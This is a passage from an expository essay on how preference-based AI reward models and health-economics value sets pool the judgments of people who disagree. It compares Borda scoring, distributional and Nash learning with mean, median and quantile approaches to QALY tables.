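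Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda score is an average of percentiles. An answer's score is the share of alternatives it beats in each rater's own ranking, averaged across raters. A student's top-ranked answer therefore gets the same contribution from that student whether it is slightly useful or determines if they can afford university. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not treat this only as a fault, since a system that gave full weight to how strongly people hold their preferences could end up serving those with the most extreme ones.

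The Borda order and the order of mean values agree, for example, when raters' deviations from the mean are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, except for some unusual distributions. The student-aid case does not meet this condition because opinions of the grant information vary much more than opinions of ordinary advice. The paper proves that no method can always recover the order of mean values from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

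The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55 per cent who want A in the earlier example claimed to prefer B to C, C's score would fall from 0.725 to 0.45, B's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with 0.55. This would still work if only about two-thirds of them did it. However, raters would need to know roughly what others prefer, and a contractor labelling unrelated pairs probably does not.

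As a partial remedy, the paper proposes distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is then the standard normal probability below

(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

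The experiment used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged about half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the two combined, without recording which criterion applied to which pair. They then used these models to score pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

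| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious scoring | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate score levels | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
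| The same, cautious scoring | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring ranks each reply by the first percentile of its range of scores, which penalises replies that do well under one instruction and badly under the other. The improvement came from this scoring, because the distributional models did worse than the standard one when they ranked replies by average score. The distributional models can also be used to detect that the data are mixed. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, the text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the combined data.

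These 2023 results concern scores for fixed replies, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on those scores. The hidden context was also a sharp division between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than differences in taste.

A range of scores for each answer also doesn't show which users gave which scores. Suppose two steps in a task are each worth 1 point to half the users and nothing to the rest. If the same half benefits both times, those users get 2 points and the others get none, but if different halves benefit, everyone gets 1 point. The range of scores for each step is the same in both cases. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, make this objection and say it matters for tasks with several linked steps, but not when a system only has to judge the risk of a single output. Their alternative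 learns a set of complete reward functions, each meant to fit a group of raters, without needing group labels.

### Near-duplicates and limited models

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with. Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, so the mix of answers being compared can be an accident of sampling. Suppose the earlier raters, who rank the answers either A, C, B or C, B, A, compare nine versions of A, nine of C and one of B. The versions of A then have the higher Borda scores, about 0.53 against 0.50 for those of C. If the developer samples four versions of B instead of one, the versions of C score higher, at about 0.57 against 0.53 for those of A, even though every rater considers the added answers worse than C.

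Removing exact copies does not solve this, because paraphrases remain. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and co-authors, who weight each answer based on how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it. Ten paraphrases then share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. The correction guarantees that adding a very close copy barely changes the scores, but the developer has to choose how to measure distance between texts. A measure that treats "take the tablet with food" and "take the tablet without food" as near-copies would make them share weight, even though they give a patient opposite instructions.

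A separate problem arises because a real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others. This can violate unanimity, the requirement that an answer everyone prefers should score higher. Suppose a deliberately crude model uses length as its only feature. Everyone prefers a correct 100-word answer to a 120-word one with an error, but 70 per cent prefer a 500-word answer to either. The model can only reward or penalise length. It learns to reward length because the comparisons with the 500-word answer involve much larger differences in length, and so affect the fit more. The faulty 120-word answer therefore scores higher than the correct one.

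Adding a feature for correctness would solve this case, but the problem is more general. Ge and co-authors, whose theorem Halpern and colleagues present, proved that for a broad family of training objectives, including Bradley-Terry, some set of answers and raters produces the same failure in any model that adds up weighted features. Later work extended the result to richer models. These proofs show that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. Modern reward models learn thousands of features during training, which may make the failure rare when raters clearly agree.

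### How much value pooling can lose

Pooled comparisons do not determine mean values, so training on them can produce a policy with a lower average value than another policy could achieve. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how large this gap can be. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the trained policy. They assume that every user's values lie between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers one answer to another with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−k × difference)), where the difference is the first answer's value minus the second's. A larger k means less noise. On this scale, the two-drug example has k = 100 when s = 1 and k = 20 when s = 5.

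Some loss is unavoidable. Let k = 5, and suppose 20 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer then has an average value of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. The minority chooses the special answer over any other 99 per cent of the time and the majority does so 38 per cent of the time, so it wins 50 per cent of comparisons overall. Every other pair also splits 50 to 50, because each user values those answers equally. The comparisons therefore don't show which answer is special. With many answers to choose from, any rule will almost certainly miss it and get an average value of 0.08, when the special answer would have given 2.5 times as much.

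When each rater gives one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is 1.08 at k = 1, about 2.5 at k = 5 and about 10 at k = 20. For pooled Bradley-Terry training without a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, the paper proves an upper limit equal to the square of this figure, or 1.17, 6.4 and 100. Several comparisons per rater can reveal more, as discussed under elicitation, but only a rule that uses the links between one person's answers can benefit. The lower limit still applies to rules, including Borda, that avoid favouring an answer which loses every majority vote.

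These are worst cases. In the two-drug example at s = 1, choosing drug A gives an average of 53.5 when the best available average is 60.6, a ratio of only 1.13.

The penalty for drift can make the loss much larger. Suppose raters mostly compare answers A and B with a third, C, that the fine-tuned model almost never produces. The reward model will fit the comparisons with C accurately but may rank A and B in the wrong order, because that pair is rare in the data. The penalty then keeps the policy from moving to C, so its choice between A and B depends on their unreliable scores. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with k. They leave open whether a developer could avoid this by comparing only answers that the fine-tuned model tends to produce.

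### Nash learning from human feedback

Forcing all answers onto one scale also hides cycles. Suppose 40 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then 65 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. Each answer loses a majority vote to another, even though every rater's ranking is consistent. The Borda rule picks B, with a score of 0.55, although most raters prefer A to B.

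Nash learning from human feedback, a method from 2024, uses the pairwise preferences directly. A developer trains a model that reads two answers together and predicts what share of people would prefer each one. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the next stage as a game between two policies, in which the goal of each is to produce the answer that more people prefer. The solution is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. For the cycle above, that policy gives A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent. Its expected wins and losses are equal against any single rival answer.

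If one answer beats every other by majority, the policy from Nash learning always gives that answer. For the raters who rank A, C, B or C, B, A, it therefore chooses A, while the Borda rule chooses C. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that this requires a flexible pairwise model. A model that predicts preferences only from the difference between two separate scores is the Bradley-Terry model again.

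In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee, even when training penalises drift. It does so because its policy must be preferred at least half the time over every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average value. Nash learning therefore does better on this measure than pooled Bradley-Terry training, but some loss is unavoidable. When every comparison splits evenly, Nash learning cannot identify the answer with the highest average value either.

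It also cannot recover which people had which preferences. With the two drugs at s = 1, it would give everyone drug A, leaving each patient in the smaller group 26 points worse off. When the policy does mix answers, each user gets one at random, so someone who dislikes long answers may still receive one. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers the population's average but not subgroups. Training a policy for each subgroup is difficult when people belong to several at once, because ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations of membership, each with only a small part of the data.

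Near-duplicate answers remain a problem too. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies of an answer do not change the outcome of the game, but copies that differ very slightly can.

### Is the disagreement only noise?

All of this matters little if raters disagree mainly by mistake. The largest relevant study is by Zhang and colleagues, who in 2024 released the individual judgments behind two existing datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Raters significantly preferred opposite answers in 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

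In samples of the disputed pairs, the researchers judged that length played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. They judged that errors in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 per cent, respectively. Raters did not judge the same pair twice, so the study does not show how much of the disagreement would persist if they did.

The team also trained reward models on the data, using an older 8-billion-parameter language model. The gap between two answers' scores was about as large when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when training used every individual judgment. In theory, an even split among raters should produce a gap of zero. But real models are trained on only a few judgments per pair and must generalise from other pairs, so the gap is a poor guide to disagreement. When the researchers used it to detect disputed pairs, it scored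 0.40 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that output a range of scores reached 0.55 to 0.65. Of these, the original method from Siththaranjan and colleagues did worst, and it also predicted raters' preferences less accurately than a standard model.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people find more than one answer to a prompt acceptable. For example, the year of independence could be 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, for Malaysia as a larger country. The study recruited 20 Malaysians from different ethnic groups, regions and generations and showed them three answers to each prompt on locally sensitive subjects. Participants could accept any number of the answers and explained each decision. After filtering, the study had 107 prompts with three participants each, for a total of 963 judgments. On 85 prompts (79 per cent), at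 least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three participants.

This shows that people often consider several answers acceptable when they can say so on a form. It is weaker evidence of organised cultural disagreement. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The case for real differences in perspective therefore depends on the written explanations. The study measured what is lost by keeping only one winner per prompt, but it did not train a reward model. Ordinary pooled training scores all the answers, so it does not discard the runners-up in the same way.

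A label may also reflect no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some judgments express stable preferences, some express weak ones that depend on how the question is worded, and some come from people who had no view but had to choose an answer. This is plausible, given that health preferences are unstable over two weeks. A disputed pair is therefore not necessarily evidence that two groups need different answers.

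### When pooling works well

Raters did not clearly disagree on most pairs in either MultiPref or HelpSteer2. Pooling averages out individual mistakes, and when all raters share the same ranking, the Borda and Copeland rules both return it. Halpern and colleagues note that pooled methods have worked in practice on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

Pooling can also be reasonable when people disagree, because the Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. C wins in the first example because nobody ranks it last. The two-drug example has no such compromise, but it would have one if patients could also take the third drug from the discussion of elicitation, which scores 70 on relief and 55 on freedom from side-effects. The larger group values this drug at 64.75, more than either of the original drugs, and the smaller group values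 it at 58. If patients choose without error, its Borda score is 0.8, against 0.4 for drug B and 0.3 for drug A. It also has the highest mean value, at about 62. The smaller group would lose 8 points compared with its favourite drug, instead of the 26 it would lose with drug A.

This defence works only if the options include a good compromise. A medium-length answer may suit both people who want a long answer and people who want a short one, but there may be no useful midpoint between answering a question and refusing to. Critics of the Borda rule also object that it rewards blandness, because an answer that offends nobody can beat a distinctive one that many people would much rather have.

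## How health value sets average a population, and what critics object to

Health economists also pool the answers of people who disagree, but they collect numbers as well as choices, so they can estimate the mean value a population gives to a health state. Anonymous comparisons of AI answers are not enough to estimate such a mean reliably. Most critics accept that economists can calculate the mean, but question whether a public body should use it and whether one table of values should replace people's own.

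### From 785 interviews to a table

*Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, by Sun, Chuang and colleagues (2022), shows how researchers build a value set. The team recruited members of the public in five regions, with quotas for age, sex, and urban or rural residence. Quotas make a sample resemble the population in those respects, but not necessarily in others that affect health values, such as religion. Between February 2020 and April 2021 the team conducted 785 interviews, following an international protocol for EQ-5D studies.

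Participants completed composite time trade-off tasks and a discrete choice experiment in which they compared pairs of health states. Composite time trade-off adds ten healthy years at the start only for states that a person considers worse than being dead, and its lowest possible value is −1.

Researchers write an EQ-5D state as five digits, one each for mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, where 1 means no problems. In the simplest regression, each level above 1 has a loss, and the value of a state is 1 minus its losses. Suppose the estimated losses are 0.05 for slight mobility problems, 0.07 for moderate pain and 0.25 for severe anxiety. State 21134 then has a value of 1 − 0.05 − 0.07 − 0.25 = 0.63. Twenty such losses determine the values of all 3,125 states in the table.

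Sun's team tried several regressions to estimate those losses. For the time trade-off answers, they tested generalised least squares, which can account for several answers coming from one person, and Tobit models, which allow for the possibility that the true value behind an answer of −1 may be lower. They also tested models in which answers vary more for some states than for others. For the choices, they used a conditional logit model. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score calculated from the losses. They also tried hybrid models, which estimate one set of losses from both kinds of answer.

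The team chose between models based on theory, whether the losses were statistically significant, and whether they were logically consistent, so that severe pain, for example, never came out better than moderate pain. These tests are sensible but involve judgment, and two models that pass them can give different tables. The published numbers are therefore estimates of the population's mean values under the chosen model, rather than a simple average of what people said.

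### The value set NICE uses in late 2026

NICE now uses the UK value set by Rowen and colleagues, the second five-level set it considered. It rejected the first, a set for England published in 2018, after an independent quality check and four expert reports raised concerns about the data and modelling. NICE noted that the English study was among the first of its kind and that the international protocol had since gained better quality controls. In the meantime, NICE told companies in its *Position statement* to convert five-level answers to the three-level values. In the consultation before the 2026 change, NICE proposed the reverse, converting older three-level data to the new set.

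Both tables may remain in use for a while. According to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, which predates the adoption, the new values would apply only to evaluations that begin after NICE publishes its updated manuals, so an appraisal already in progress would finish with the old values.

### Mean, median and mode

Schneider illustrates the problem with averages using data from the interviews behind the older UK set. State 11131 on the three-level questionnaire means extreme pain or discomfort and no other problems. Its 735 valuations have a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.43, and 58 per cent of the respondents would prefer a value above the mean. The mean is low because some people gave strongly negative values, and one person who moves from 0 to −1 shifts it as much as ten people who each move down by 0.1.

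The difference between the mean and median values could affect a funding decision. At the mean, a treatment that costs £20,000 a year and removes the pain completely would gain 0.76 QALYs a year and cost about £26,300 per QALY, near the bottom of NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000. At the median, it would gain 0.57 QALYs a year and cost about £35,100 per QALY, just above the range.

Schneider objects that the mean gives more influence to people with extreme values, which conflicts with the principle of one person, one vote. The reply is that a mean is supposed to reflect how strongly people feel. Someone who would rather die than live in extreme pain has a stronger reason to want it treated than someone who finds it bearable, but a vote would count both equally. Devlin, Shah and Buckingham (2017) point out in *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of ‘Average’ Preferences*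 that the mean also has a practical advantage, because multiplying it by the number of people gives the total. This is not generally true of a median.

This defence depends on the extreme answers being accurate measures of strong feeling, which Devlin and her co-authors give reasons to doubt. When 443 people in the UK valued state 32442, four values (−1, 0, 0.5 and 1) made up 37 per cent of the answers. The mean was 0.38, the median 0.50 and the most common value 1. In other interviews, some people gave every state the same high or low value, perhaps to mean "good" or "bad". The results also varied with the interviewer.

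The paper assesses three kinds of average against four criteria:

| Criterion | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects the majority's view | No | No | Not necessarily |
| Gives everyone equal weight | Yes, but a few extreme answers can dominate | No | Yes |
| Avoids excluding people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separates better states from worse ones | Yes | Possibly | No |

The paper marks the median down on equal weight because the median is only the middle person's value. That verdict is debatable, since everyone's answer counts equally in determining who is in the middle. The median's failure to separate states is a more serious weakness. In the study of 443 people, full health had the same median value, 1, as slight mobility problems alone, slight pain alone and slight anxiety alone. A drug that cured any of these would therefore gain no QALYs under a table of medians. The mode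 is even less useful. Schneider found that the most common value for extreme pain was 1, but 90 per cent of respondents preferred a lower one.

A weakness of the mean is that researchers often drop extreme answers that would otherwise dominate it. The older UK study also left out 399 participants, or 12 per cent, because of missing answers. If their mean value for a state was 0.3 lower than everyone else's, leaving them out raised the overall mean by 0.036. Schneider recommends estimating missing answers statistically, and he would not automatically remove preferences that seem irrational. For example, someone who refuses to give up any years of life may believe that life is sacred.

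Some answers, however, cannot be used. Devlin and colleagues mention respondents in an earlier study who rated being dead at both 100, for heaven, and 0, for hell. Keeping every answer also means keeping those from people who misunderstood the task. NICE's rejection of the 2018 English set shows that a public body may consider reliable data as important as complete representation.

### A majority that the medians contradict

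The median looks like a democratic compromise, because no majority wants a higher value and no majority wants a lower one. Schneider shows that this works only for one state at a time. In his example, three people value two health states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.65 | 0.44 | State 1 |
| Second person | 0.94 | 0.83 | State 1 |
| Third person | 0.34 | 0.98 | State 2 |
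| Median | 0.65 | 0.83 | State 2 |

Two of the three people prefer state 1, but the medians rank state 2 higher. The median for state 1 comes from the first person and the median for state 2 from the second, so the comparison doesn't reflect any one person's preference. The means also rank state 2 higher, at 0.75 against 0.64. That ranking is clearly justified for means, because the third person's preference for state 2 is twice as strong as the other two preferences combined. Supporters of the median can't use this argument if they chose the median to keep strength of feeling out of the result.

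Schneider's alternative is to keep individual valuations separate until the funding decision. Each person's values would determine how many QALYs a programme produces from that person's point of view. If the resulting cost per QALY is within the threshold, the person counts as voting for the programme, and the health system adopts it if a majority votes in favour. A computer can work out the votes from survey answers and trial results, so nobody has to cast a ballot.

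Suppose a programme moves patients from state 1 to state 2 for ten years and costs £30,000 per patient, and the threshold is £30,000 per QALY. Each patient gains 1.07 QALYs using the means, at about £28,000 per QALY, or 1.8 QALYs using the medians, at about £16,700 per QALY. Both figures are below the threshold, so the programme would be adopted with either table. It would lose a vote by two to one, because the first two people think it would make patients worse off.

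The proposal gives everyone equal weight and shows how many people support a decision. Schneider also describes its drawbacks. A narrow majority who see a small benefit could outvote a large minority who see a serious loss. Votes on more than two programmes can produce problems such as cycles, which also affect majority votes on AI answers. The health system would need every survey participant's values for all the health states, as well as detailed data on patients' outcomes. He does not expect the method to replace value sets soon.

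The threshold is a further difficulty, because it represents the health that the same money would produce elsewhere in the system. Someone who assigns twice as large a loss as another person to every state of ill health will count twice as many QALYs from a new programme that improves quality of life, but will also count more QALYs from the existing services it would displace. If everyone votes with the same threshold, people who assign large losses to ill health will support many programmes that they would reject if the calculation included what those programmes displace.

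### A common table and people's own values

Even a value set that everyone accepts as a fair average would not measure how well off patients are by their own standards. With a common table t, the total is

QALYs = sum over people i and states h of t(h) × years that i spends in h

If pᵢ is the value that person i gives to a state, the total by people's own values is

own-value total = sum over people i and states h of pᵢ(h) × years that i spends in h

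The totals are equal if t is the mean of the same people's values and if the time people spend in a state is unrelated to how they value it. The second condition may roughly hold when illness strikes at random and everyone gets the same treatment, but it fails when patients choose treatments that suit them.

The two-drug example shows how large the difference can be. The figures below are averages per patient, with each drug's mean value as the common table. They rest on the assumption that one person's points are worth the same as another's.

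| Arrangement | Value by the common table | Value by patients' own values |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes drug A | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Everyone takes drug B | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Each patient takes the drug they prefer | 56.3 | 63.9 |

Patients do best by their own values when each takes the drug they prefer. But this arrangement scores lower on the common table than giving everyone drug B, because the 60 per cent who choose drug A get the one with the lower mean. A health system that relied on the table alone would therefore count patients' choices as a loss of health.

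Schneider thinks QALYs make more sense under extra-welfarism, an approach in health economics that draws on Amartya Sen's criticism of judging policies only by people's utility. It treats health as valuable to society in itself, and it allows people other than the patients to decide how valuable each state is. On this reading, the table provides a common unit, just as a school system can grade all pupils on one scale even though they care about different subjects. It isn't meant to measure patients' satisfaction, so not measuring it is not a failure.

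This answers the complaint that the two totals differ, but an extra-welfarist must then either accept that health, as society measures it, is lower when each patient takes the drug they prefer, or add patients' freedom to choose as a separate consideration. The theory also gives no particular reason to use the mean. Devlin and colleagues searched its literature for guidance on averaging and found none. The closest thing they found was a 1989 remark by Anthony Culyer, one of the theory's main developers, that an extra-welfarist might follow the majority view on the value of life, but a mean does not necessarily match the majority view.

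### People who use a wider range

A mean gives more influence to people who spread their values more widely. In the OPUF pilot, people's values for the worst state ran from 0.7 to −3.2. Full health is valued at 1, so the person at one extreme had a range of 0.3 and the person at the other had a range of 4.2. If each moves a state by a tenth of their own range, the person with the wider range changes the mean 14 times as much.

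Composite time trade-off limits this effect by giving everyone the same number of years to trade. This sets a floor of −1, so nobody's values can span a range above 2. Devlin and colleagues consider this democratically fair, but some people run out of years before the two options seem equal to them. Allowing those people more years would measure their values better, but would also increase their influence on the average.

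Large differences remain even with the floor. A proposed solution is relative utilitarianism, a rule that rescales each person's values to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best before averaging them. In this invented case, two people have a narrow range and one has a wide range:

| | Extreme pain | Unable to walk | Worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first two people | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
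| Third person | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Each of the first two, rescaled | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third person, rescaled | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mean after rescaling | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0 |

Being unable to walk has the worse original mean because the third person's range is five times as wide as the others'. After rescaling, extreme pain has the worse mean, which matches the view of two of the three people.

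A critic can reply that the third person may really find illness five times as bad, and that rescaling discards this information. The German retest of OPUF weakens this reply. It found that the factor that anchors each person's values to death, and so largely sets their range, was very unstable over two weeks. If other methods measure range as poorly, range is a weak basis for giving one person more influence than another. Time trade-off interviews may measure it better.

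Rescaling also changes the value of being dead. In the example, it becomes −1.5 for the first two people and 0.5 for the third. Because zero no longer means dead, researchers cannot use the table to weigh longer life against better life until they also average the rescaled values of being dead. People with narrow ranges then have the most influence on that average. Someone who values the worst state at 0.95, for example, would have a rescaled value of −19 for being dead. Someone who gives every state a value of 1 has no range, so the calculation would divide by zero.

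### Estimating values below −1

The floor creates a statistical problem as well, because an answer of −1 may hide a much lower value. Value-set researchers often deal with this by fitting a Tobit model, and the protocol for the new UK study committed its researchers to versions of it. Manski and Mullahy (2026) criticise this practice in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Health Policy?*

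A basic Tobit model assumes that people's true values for a state follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same spread for every state. It uses the answers above the floor to estimate how far the curve extends below it. Suppose the curve for a severe state has a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. About 31 per cent of people would have true values below −1, and the model would give them an average of about −1.5, although the lowest value they could report was −1. The estimated mean for the state would be −0.6, whereas counting those people's values as −1 would give a mean of about −0.45.

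If the bell curve is wrong, the estimate can be wrong. Suppose nine-tenths of the people at the floor meant exactly −1 and the rest would have gone down to −10. The true mean would be about −0.73, but the recorded answers would be the same. The median would be −0.6 in every case, because lowering values already below the median doesn't change it.

The model also has a problem at the top of the scale. Full health has a value of 1 by definition, so nobody can value a state more highly. But if a mild state has a mean of 0.9 and the same standard deviation of 0.8, the bell curve puts 45 per cent of people above 1. Models that allow a different spread for each state, like some of those in the Swedish study, can reduce this problem. Manski and Mullahy accept that treating the floor as a limit on measurement is defensible, but they find it hard to see what a value above full health could mean.

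Ignoring the floor also means assuming that nobody would have gone below −1. Devlin and colleagues think some people would have, and they describe a model that allows for hidden lower values as a neat compromise. They were discussing the English value set, which came from a study Devlin led and which NICE later rejected. A cautious approach would be to publish the mean under several assumptions about the hidden values, so that a committee could see whether its decision depends on which assumption is used.

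### Judging a policy by a quantile

Manski and Mullahy also propose replacing the mean with quantile welfare as the goal of policy. A planner picks a position in the population, such as the median or the 25th percentile, and chooses the policy that gives the highest welfare at that position. Choosing a lower position shows more concern for the worst off. At the extreme, the planner considers only the worst-off person, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

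The method needs less information about strength of preference than a mean does. Manski and Mullahy compare people by matching each health outcome with a number of healthy years. If someone prefers six healthy years to ten years in some health state, but prefers those ten years to five healthy ones, the ten years are worth between five and six healthy years to that person. They do not assume that a person's sixth year is worth as much as the first, an assumption that can distort ordinary time trade-off values. Researchers still have to assume that a given number of healthy years represents the same level of welfare for everyone.

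The choice of position can decide the result. In the two-drug example, patients' own values are distributed as follows:

| Position in the population | Everyone takes drug A | Everyone takes drug B |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 40 | 57 |
| Median | 62.5 | 57 |
| 90th percentile | 62.5 | 66 |

A planner who compares medians picks drug A, while one who compares either the 10th or the 90th percentiles picks drug B, which also has the higher mean. Replacing the mean with a quantile therefore still requires a value judgment, and Manski and Mullahy say that planners would have to consider which quantile matters.

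The paper tests the approach on a million simulated people over ten years. For ill health, the simulated interviews gave only ranges for the mean and median QALYs, and these ranges overlapped for the states reported. The results therefore do not show that choosing between the mean and median would matter much for those states, and they rest on invented distributions.

The result for people in full health shows how a planner who looked only at the median could overlook the benefit of preventing deaths. These people had a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, so 60 per cent survived all ten years. Their median was 10 QALYs and their mean 7.62. A treatment that halved the risk of death would raise the mean to about 8.7 but leave the median at 10.

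One solution, from Manski's earlier work on individual decisions, is to compare a second quantile when the first is tied. Here the 25th percentile would rise from 5 years to 10, so the planner would choose the treatment. This works for exact ties, but the planner would still choose a policy with a slightly better median, however many deaths it caused elsewhere in the distribution.

A health system also could not adopt the method just by publishing a table of medians. The mean QALYs of a population can be calculated from the mean value of each state, provided that values are unrelated to who ends up in which state. Medians do not combine in this way, so researchers would need the whole distribution of people's values and the distribution of health outcomes, which is close to what Schneider's voting scheme requires.

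### Patients' values or the public's

So far, the values have come from members of the public imagining health states that most of them have never experienced. One reason to ask them is that they pay for the health service and may need it one day, but patients know from experience what the states are like.

Sweden has tried both approaches. In *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* (Burström, Sun and colleagues, 2013), people valued their own current health. More than 45,000 people took part in the survey behind these values, according to *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system*, a study of hip-replacement patients that compared eight value sets. The time trade-off values run from 0.34 for the worst state on the three-level questionnaire to 0.97 for no problems on any dimension. In the new UK set, for which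 people imagined the states, the worst state has a value of −0.567.

Moving a patient from the worst health state to the best for one year gains 0.63 QALYs on the Swedish scale and 1.567 on the UK scale. An extra year of life in the worst state adds 0.34 QALYs on the Swedish scale but counts as a loss on the UK scale. The comparison is rough because the countries and questionnaires differ, but it shows that experience-based values do not always favour patients. They tend to favour treatments that extend life with a serious condition, and they reduce the measured benefit of treatments that relieve it.

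Patients may rate their own poor health higher than the public does because they have adapted to it, or because they have discovered that it is less bad than outsiders imagine. Supporters of using patients' values consider this relevant knowledge. Supporters of using the public's values can reply that someone who has learned to live with severe pain would still benefit greatly from losing it. Patient surveys may also be unrepresentative, because people in the worst states may be too ill to answer and those who do answer may be coping unusually well.

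Devlin and colleagues note that extra-welfarism allows values to come from the public, an expert body or a citizens' jury, and leaves the choice to the decision maker. Patients disagree with one another, so a table of their mean values would have the same problems with extreme answers and differing ranges as a table of the public's.

### Who should choose the averaging rule

If no average is clearly best, someone still has to pick one. Devlin and colleagues point out that putting the choice to a vote leads to a regress, because people would first have to agree how to count that vote. They conclude that economists should not make the choice alone. They recommend that researchers publish several value sets based on different averages, show how widely people's values vary, and leave the decision to the body responsible for the policy. Dewitt and colleagues, also writing in 2017, would let stakeholders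 choose the rule.

Letting people choose the rule is risky because those who know how each rule affects them can pick the one that benefits them. A company selling a painkiller would want the mean value for extreme pain in Schneider's data, and the funder might want the median. Lamb reports that the pharmaceutical industry's trade association reviewed 71 NICE appraisals and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines because of the recent change of value set. The association's members sell those medicines, so they have a financial interest in which value set NICE uses. Stakeholders could reduce this problem by agreeing on a rule before anyone calculates its effect on particular treatments.

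*Public values and plurality in health priority setting* considers deliberation as another way to deal with disagreement. Surveys generally don't ask people for the reasons behind their values. Two people may both refuse to trade any years of life, one out of religious conviction and the other because the question was confusing, and an average treats their answers identically. Discussion could reveal this difference, as well as opposing convictions that no average represents well. Devlin and colleagues cite a study of health priorities that found a few strong, conflicting viewpoints and warned against both averaging them and deciding by majority.

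But deliberation is slow, and confident participants can sway quieter ones. A group would also probably struggle to discuss 3,125 health states one by one. Participants could more realistically debate a few questions of principle, such as whether extreme answers should count in full, and leave researchers to calculate the table.

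## Reward models fitted to the individual

Individual reward models keep the differences between people, which value sets and pooled reward models average away. But each person makes far too few comparisons to train a separate model on their data alone.

### Why twenty comparisons cannot train a model

A language model converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called features. The simplest reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues list language models with between 768 and 12,288 features. *EXACT* (2026) reports that the average user in PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, made about 20 comparisons, and some made only about 10. With 4,096 weights and only 20 comparisons, an engineer can almost always find weights that reproduce every choice, even if the user chose at random. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model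 will predict the user's next choice.

*EXACT* tests this approach on ten randomly drawn PRISM users, training a small add-on to a language model on each person's comparisons alone, and repeats the test with two more random draws. Average accuracy with three different base models was 55, 59 and 50 per cent, where guessing gives 50. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a pooled Bradley-Terry model, which ignores who is choosing, scored 63 per cent on a version of PRISM prepared for personalisation research. Using a language model almost nine times as large made no real difference. The two papers used different selections of users, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign that a separate model per person is worthwhile.

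### Shared features and personal weights

Reward models fitted to the individual usually use everyone's data to learn what preferences depend on, and each person's data only to learn how much each of those factors matters to that person. This approach comes from collaborative ranking, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of many people.

A table of scores with a row for each of 1,000 users and a column for each of 10,000 answers has ten million cells, and the users' comparisons provide information about very few of them. But if people's tastes vary in only five ways, the whole table can be computed from five weights per user and five feature scores per answer, or 55,000 numbers in total. The score in each cell is the sum of the user's weights, each multiplied by the answer's score for that feature.

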